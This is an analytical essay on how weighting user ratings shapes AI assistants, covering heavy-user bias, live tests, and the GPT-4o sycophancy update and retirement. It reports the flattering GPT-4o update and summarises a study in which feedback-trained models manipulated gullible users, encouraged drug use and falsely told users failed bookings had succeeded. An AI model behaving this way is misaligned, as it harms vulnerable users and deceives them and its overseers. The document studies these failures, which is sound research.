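How much new weights change a trained model depends on how many ratings come from heavy users and how far their opinions differ from everyone else's. With two groups, the covariance identity becomes a simple product. Suppose heavy users make up a fraction *h* of raters and give a fraction *s* of the ratings. If they approve some behaviour at rate *p*_H and other raters at rate *p*_L, switching from per-user to per-rating weights changes the overall approval rate by

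$$(s-h)(p_H-p_L)$$

Public datasets allow rough estimates of *s* and *h*, but researchers have published very little about the difference in opinion.

### How concentrated ratings are

Arena's visitors averaged fewer than three votes each in the early data that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, but a few people voted far more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined a public release of Arena votes from 13,383 users and found that only 115 had voted at least 25 times. Those 115 averaged 59 different prompts each, and one submitted 380. Everyone else voted at least once, so the 115, who were fewer than 1% of the users, supplied at most about a third of the votes. If they liked some trait 10 points more than other voters did, counting every vote would raise its approval by no more than about 3 points.

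*3D Arena* (2025) reports newer figures from a similar site for comparing computer-generated 3D models. The site collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7% of users voted more than 50 times, which the paper describes as broad participation rather than dominance by a few "super voters". But based on the published figures, those users could have cast anything from 12% to about 65% of the votes. A 10-point difference in taste between them and the other users would shift the pooled result by between 1 and 6 points.

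It's unclear whether heavy voters have different tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of the 115 voters and compared each ranking with the one from all the votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo scores and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking misrepresents most people. But I would expect low correlations even if everyone had the same taste, because 59 votes spread over 20 models give each model only about six appearances. The large gap between the two correlations, which come from the same votes, also suggests a lot of noise.

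 A more useful comparison would be between the 115 as a group and everyone else, since that difference determines what the weights change.

No company seems to have published comparable counts for a deployed assistant.

### How far new weights move a model

No public study isolates the effect of switching between per-rating and per-user weights in a deployed assistant. The citizens' panel trial changed the demographic mix along with the weights, and other studies cover related questions.

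The closest test was on OPPO's phone assistant, where Shi and colleagues gave frequent clickers less weight and the click rate rose among everyone else. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be more than six standard errors if every display were independent, so repeated displays to the same people would have to inflate the variance about tenfold to make it statistically insignificant. Still, the user weights raised the overall click rate by only 5.7%, while the other three changes they tested, such as daily retraining, raised it by 11.6% to 20.1%.

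Frequent clickers had no detectable loss in that test, possibly because the model has access to each person's history and can suggest different questions to different people. A developer who must choose one default tone for everyone would face a harder trade-off.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each, then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from one social group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, the gap was 5.0 points between models trained on liberal and conservative ratings, and 4.7 between those trained on White and Black raters' ratings. Everyone gave the same number of ratings, so per-rating and per-user weights were identical. Reweighting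 would probably have a smaller effect on questions that divide people this much, because it only changes the mix of raters, whereas this study replaced one group with another.

A small effect can still decide which model a company releases. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the votes with the most influence on Arena's ranking, removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, changed which model came first. New user weights wouldn't target influential votes so precisely, but they would affect far more votes, so they could easily reorder models with nearly equal scores. Arena already reweights votes to correct for how often it shows each model, and could use the same calculation to correct for how often each person votes.

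### When the model changes who rates

So far the ratings have been fixed. In a product, people react to each new version by using it more or less, which changes the next set of ratings.

Suppose the pooled approval rate is *x̄* over *T* ratings, and user *i* approves a fraction *p*ᵢ of answers. One more rating from that user changes the pooled rate, on average, by

$$\frac{T\bar x+p_i}{T+1}-\bar x=\frac{p_i-\bar x}{T+1}$$

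When every rating counts equally, extra ratings from a user raise the average whenever that user's satisfaction is above it. A system therefore scores better if satisfied users use it more, even if nobody likes it any better. In the earlier example of one heavy user and 1,000 light users, doubling the heavy user's ratings from 1,000 to 2,000 raises per-rating approval of the warm style from 65% to 73%. With square-root weights, approval rises only from 41.5% to 42.1%, and with equal voice it stays at 40%.

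The effect can reverse a choice between two versions. Suppose half of a company's users prefer warm answers and the other half prefer plain ones. The company tests a warm version and a plain version on similar groups:

| | Warm version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among users who prefer warmth | 80% | 50% |
| Approval among users who prefer plainness | 40% | 75% |
| Weekly ratings from each user who prefers warmth | 20 | 10 |
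| Weekly ratings from each user who prefers plainness | 10 | 10 |
| Per-user approval | 60% | 62.5% |
| Per-rating approval | 66.7% | 62.5% |

The plain version has higher approval per user, but the warm version wins if every rating counts equally, because the people who like it use it twice as much. People who prefer plain answers may leave once they have one. If they also doubled their use when they got the version they liked, the two versions would tie at 66.7%.

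Suppose the company releases the warm version. Users who prefer warmth now supply two-thirds of the ratings. If the company compares the two styles again using that mix of raters, warmth leads by 66.7% to 58.3%, although nobody's taste has changed.

A single training run on a fixed reward model can't create this incentive, because the ratings are already in and the reward model scores each answer without data on whether the user later returns. The incentive arises over repeated rounds of collecting ratings, training and choosing what to release. The company can create it unintentionally by repeatedly choosing the version with the highest pooled score. However, a reward model that predicts whether a user will reply rewards continued use directly, even within a single run.

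Companies have good reason to repeat the cycle. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from users of the latest version and one on prompts from users of earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts raised engagement per active user by 10.6% and the share of users who were active by 1.6%. Paid annotators supplied the main preference signal, so Meta's users mostly influenced which conversations the model trained on, rather than which answers counted as good.

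### Who takes part in a live test

Averaging by user removes the reward for volume, but a short live test still includes too many heavy users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. In general, someone who visits on any given day with probability *p* appears in a *k*-day test with probability

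$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In a one-week test, a company would see every daily user but only about 21% of people who visit once a month on average. Even with equal weights, daily users as a group would count nearly five times as much as they should relative to monthly users.

Wang and colleagues show that doubling the length of the test roughly halves this bias. They also propose a correction that recalculates the result with each day left out in turn and extrapolates from the difference. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to about zero. But it assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. That may be reasonable for a new button on a search page, but not for a chatbot whose developers are trying to make people return.

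*Quality Over Clicks* (2026), which describes question suggestions in a shopping app, reports both the number of different people who chat and the total number of chat interactions. Reporting both helps because if interactions rise much faster than the number of people, the growth comes mainly from people who were already chatting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

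In the live test, users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, although none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

We can't tell whether heavy users caused the problem, because OpenAI has not said how it weighted users in the thumbs data or in the live test. Its explanation concerns the weights between reward signals. OpenAI believes that the new thumbs signal and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

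Equal voice would have helped only if people who rate a lot were unusually fond of flattery. If most people in the test liked the new version slightly better, the per-user average would have favoured it too. The test may also have been too short. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

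A live test at Meta revealed a bad update. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model won 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9% and the share of users who were active barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against an unreliable reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. A limit like this reduces the damage from a misleading reward model however users are weighted.

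### Flattery and departures under equal voice

If flattery raises every user's approval by five points, it also raises the per-user average by five points. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, so a model trained to predict these ratings learns to score them highly. Dividing each rating's weight by the user's number of ratings doesn't remove that association.

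*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar problem in thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Users tended to rate conversations favourably when they had "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant might undermine the person's judgement or agency. The researchers warn that training on such feedback could create bad incentives. The evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

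Equal voice also fails to count people who have left. If user *i* leaves a group of *N* equally weighted users, the group's average changes by

$$\frac{\bar x-p_i}{N-1}$$

so it rises whenever a dissatisfied user leaves. Suppose 50 people approve 90% of answers and another 50 approve 30%. The average is 60%. If 40 of the dissatisfied users leave, it rises to 80%, although nobody is happier with the assistant. Long-term satisfaction has the same flaw if a company measures it only among people who stay.

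Meta's measure of engagement per active user has this problem too. If 800 people send 12 messages a week and 200 send two, the average is 10. If the 200 leave, it rises to 12. The share of users who are active would fall, however, because it is calculated over everyone in the test, including those who leave. Both measures rose for Meta's most successful versions, so departures can't explain those gains. A company could do the same with ratings by fixing the list of users at the start of a test and asking those who leave for a final rating.

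### When a model can tell users apart

User weights settle disagreements when a model has to treat everyone the same way. They have much less effect if the model can treat people differently. Williams and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate the users who are susceptible to it while behaving normally with everyone else.

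Williams and colleagues trained small language models on simulated conversations in four settings: therapy, ticket booking, advice about risky actions, and political questions. A second language model played the user and rated each conversation on a 10-point scale. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained on those labels, and repeated the process. The trained models encouraged drug use in therapy conversations and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

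The researchers then made only some of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The background information described these users as gullible and the rest as independent. Even when gullible users were 2% of the population, the models learned to behave harmfully toward them and normally toward nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding training data about harmless behaviour rarely helped. When another model screened out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about reservations but started talking people out of making them.

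A short calculation shows why equal voice wouldn't prevent this. Let *W*_g be the total weight of group *g*, and let *p*_g(*b*_g) be its approval when the model behaves toward it in manner *b*_g. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_g W_g\,p_g(b_g)$$

If the model must behave the same way toward everyone, the weights determine which group's preferences it follows. If it can have a separate *b*_g for each group, the best choice is whatever that group approves most, as long as the group's weight is positive. Halving the gullible users' weight may slow the learning, but it doesn't change the incentive to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of examples from such users matters more than their share of the data.

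The simulated users had clear descriptions, which made them easier to classify than real people. But assistants that remember past conversations have plenty of information about their users. Later findings from Claude's thumbs data also make it more plausible that some real users reward answers that are bad for them. Follow-up ratings would address this problem more directly than changing the weights.

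### Caps on each person's contribution

Developers in other areas of machine learning limit how much one person can affect a model, usually for privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model would come out almost the same if its developer left out any one person's data. A common method combines all of a person's data into one proposed change to the model, *u*ᵢ, and shrinks it if it's larger than a limit *C*:

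$$u_i\;\rightarrow\;u_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right)$$

The developer then sums everyone's changes and adds random noise in proportion to the limit, *C*. Without this limit, someone with thousands of ratings could move the model so far that hiding their influence would take an impractical amount of noise.

This limits heavy users' influence without raising anyone else's, so it works like partial weighting with a cap. A low limit requires less noise but discards more of what heavy users contribute. The limit is meant to protect heavy users' privacy, but it also weakens the incentive to attract more ratings from satisfied users, because ratings beyond it add little or no influence.

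Only a low cap has that effect. In the table of warm and plain versions, satisfied users went from 10 ratings a week to 20. A weekly cap of 200, which was OpenAI's limit on prompts per customer for InstructGPT, would leave the warm version's unearned lead intact. A cap of 10 would remove it, but everyone in the example would then have the same weight, which is equal voice.

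## The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users can disagree about whether a company should keep a model, as well as how it should train one. GPT-4o, the model that received the flattering update of April 2025, divided ChatGPT's users over whether to keep it when OpenAI removed it, brought it back and removed it again. By the end, a small group cared a great deal about keeping it, and nearly everyone else was using a newer model.

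### Removal, return and retirement

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT at the same time. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) noted that consumers got no notice, although developers could still use the old models through the API, OpenAI's paid interface for software.

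Many users complained on Reddit. Some said the change had broken their way of working, and others felt bereft. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers cancelled. Within a day or so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12, it was available again to all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

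On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had better personalities, stronger support for creative work and adjustable styles, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use.

*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that safety also played a part. People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. OpenAI did not give harm as a reason in its public announcement.

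More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions through the API. API access will also end, on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

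### What the 0.1% counts

Journalists turned the percentage into different numbers of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026) applied it to more than 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. The second calculation applies a daily percentage to a weekly total. This is valid only if OpenAI divided its daily count by weekly users, and the announcement doesn't define "users".

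Even a correct daily count would miss people who chose GPT-4o only on some days. If 100,000 people chose it on a typical day and each used it two days a week, about 350,000 different people would have used it each week.

A bigger problem is that most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. It was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. If one daily user in 20 had a plan that included it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The 0.1% figure doesn't measure what free users would have picked.

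Fewer people also use a model when they have to select it from a menu. When Plus subscribers had to select a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) themselves, 7% used one on a given day, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quotes. After GPT-5 began switching automatically, 24% did. Most people use the default, so GPT-4o's small share in 2026 understates how many people would have been happy with it, and its huge share before August 2025 overstates how many preferred it.

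OpenAI had also made GPT-4o less attractive to the people who liked it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to another model "regardless of which model a person first selected", according to a statement that Wu quotes. Some people may have stopped selecting GPT-4o because they no longer reliably got it, and those who had cancelled their subscriptions in August were not counted. The 0.1% is best read as the share of users who wanted the model enough to pay, search a menu for it and put up with being switched to another model.

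### Who protested, and why

The protest distorts the picture in the other direction. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28.1% of them. If each account counted once, those ten would have 2.6% of the weight.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Lai classes 13%, including some of the same posts, as "instrumental dependency", but most of these were about feeling valued or understood. Only 3.7% of all posts mentioned productivity or automation. People whose work suffered may have been less inclined to post about it, or may have adapted more quickly.

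Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of the sorting. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. Much of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had treated its users, and a company that used the volume of protest to measure users' love for GPT-4o would overestimate it.

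Still, some of the protesters cancelled subscriptions, losing everything else those included, or spent hours rebuilding the chatbot through the API. These sacrifices are better evidence of a strong preference than a thumbs-up is. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid". A person can depend on such an aid without compulsion, as others depend on glasses.

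Other testimony is harder to interpret. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned it would be withdrawn. In one of the posts in Lai's study, a user credits the model with saving them from anxiety and depression and calls it "my everything". Both people describe large benefits and a dependence that might worry a friend. Such grief could reflect either a strong preference or a compulsion, and neither Lai nor Wu could ask the people who posted whether they wished they used the model less.

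OpenAI's training methods may have contributed to the attachment. The Journal reports that the company showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of the model's successors, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, and adds that this would make the attachment itself a safety concern. The protest would then also be a poor guide to what those users would have wanted before they used the model.

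### What each position would have advised

The advice depends on whether OpenAI was setting a default or deciding which optional models to keep. Everyone gets the default, whereas an optional model affects people who don't choose it mainly through the cost of running it.

Weighting feedback by use would not have changed the choice of default model in February. Even if each GPT-4o user sent 20 times as many messages as the average user, the group would have sent only about 2% of all messages. Someone who favours **counting every rating** would have had a better case in August, when the heaviest users had the most routines to lose. That would have been a reason to keep GPT-4o available while people adjusted. To justify doing more, OpenAI would have needed the same people to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, because ratings of GPT-4o alone can't show which model they preferred.

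Under **equal voice**, the August protest would have counted for little, since it came from a few hundred accounts, a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI should instead have asked a random sample of users, including the free users whom the compromise left out. Equal voice doesn't clearly favour the February retirement, because the 99.9% of users who chose other models weren't voting to remove GPT-4o. If they were all indifferent and abstained, the 0.1% who chose it would win. If they all slightly preferred that OpenAI spend the money on newer models, the 0.1% would lose however much they cared, which is an extreme form of the intensity problem. Usage figures can't settle the question because they don't record what the 99.9% thought.

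Those who want **strength of preference to count at a cost** would ask how much each side stood to lose. Let *d* be what GPT-4o was worth each month to a person who chose it, compared with the next best model, and let *c* be the monthly cost of keeping it to each other user. Keeping it was worthwhile if

$$0.001\,d > 0.999\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > 999\,c$$

If *d* was $20, keeping the model made sense as long as it cost everyone else less than two cents each, or about $2 million a month in total with 100,000 GPT-4o users. The advice would have been to bring the model back at a price in August, and to keep it in February if its users would cover the cost. OpenAI's compromise resembled this, but a $20 subscription also buys access to many other things, so we can't infer much about *d* from it. We don't know *c* either. A ballot with fixed credits would have been harder for the minority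 to win. If the 0.1% cast ten votes each, they would lose if everyone else cast more than about a hundredth of a vote against them on average.

Someone who would **discount heavy use** would have distrusted the protest in its first days, because users did not yet know how they would feel after a month with GPT-5. It would have been sensible to bring GPT-4o back temporarily and survey users some weeks later. By February, OpenAI needed to know how many of the remaining users were glad of the time they spent with GPT-4o and how many wanted help to stop. Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". But retiring the model goes well beyond discounting heavy use, because it takes the model away from both Ana and Ben, so the charge of paternalism is much stronger.

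If GPT-4o put some users in serious danger, OpenAI would not be obliged to keep it, however users' preferences were weighted. The public evidence of how dangerous it was is incomplete. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has compiled involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default on the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably feature in most such cases even if it were no riskier than other models. To tell whether it was riskier, OpenAI would have needed to compare rates of harm per user for GPT-4o and its replacements among people who used them for similar conversations.

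### Letting users choose instead

A company can avoid some of these disputes by letting people choose. Giving one person warmer answers doesn't change anyone else's, so users don't need to vote on warmth. Altman drew this lesson in August 2025, when he wrote that ChatGPT needed more customization of personality for each user (*ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*). By January, users could pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately.

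These settings work best for people who know what they want and can describe it. They were less useful to people who said that no other model felt like GPT-4o. The company also still has to choose a default, which matters a great deal because so few people change it. On February 10, 2026, three days before the retirement, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to be "more measured and grounded in tone". Anyone who had never opened the settings got the new tone automatically.

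A company also has to train each style. If it trains "Friendly" on ratings from the people who select that style, it has to decide again how much each person counts, and heavy users may make up a larger share of this smaller group. Choice also doesn't help someone who keeps selecting a model they wish they could leave. A limit they could set in advance would be more useful to them.

Safety rules restrict the choice of model in emotional conversations, where it matters most to people like GPT-4o's admirers. A user could select GPT-4o for how it responded in those conversations, but ChatGPT could then switch them to a different model. OpenAI could have let adults turn this off, but the people most at risk might have been among the first to do so. Any rule OpenAI chose would have applied to all adult users.

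Keeping old models available also costs money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to their number. It promises to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, but it does not promise to keep them all running. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic made an exception for that model, which was popular, and let paying users keep talking to it after its retirement in January 2026. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every later model. A company that can afford to keep only a few old models running still has to compare how much different groups of users care about them.

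Some of GPT-4o's supporters have proposed a way to keep the model available without OpenAI paying to run it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a campaigner's request in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that others could run it. But OpenAI could then no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model if it proved harmful.

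Users are likely to demand again that old models be kept. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. The model's fans considered its replacement inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). GPT-4o's supporters had called this line of models cold, which suggests that some of the attachment comes from getting used to a model, whatever its manner.
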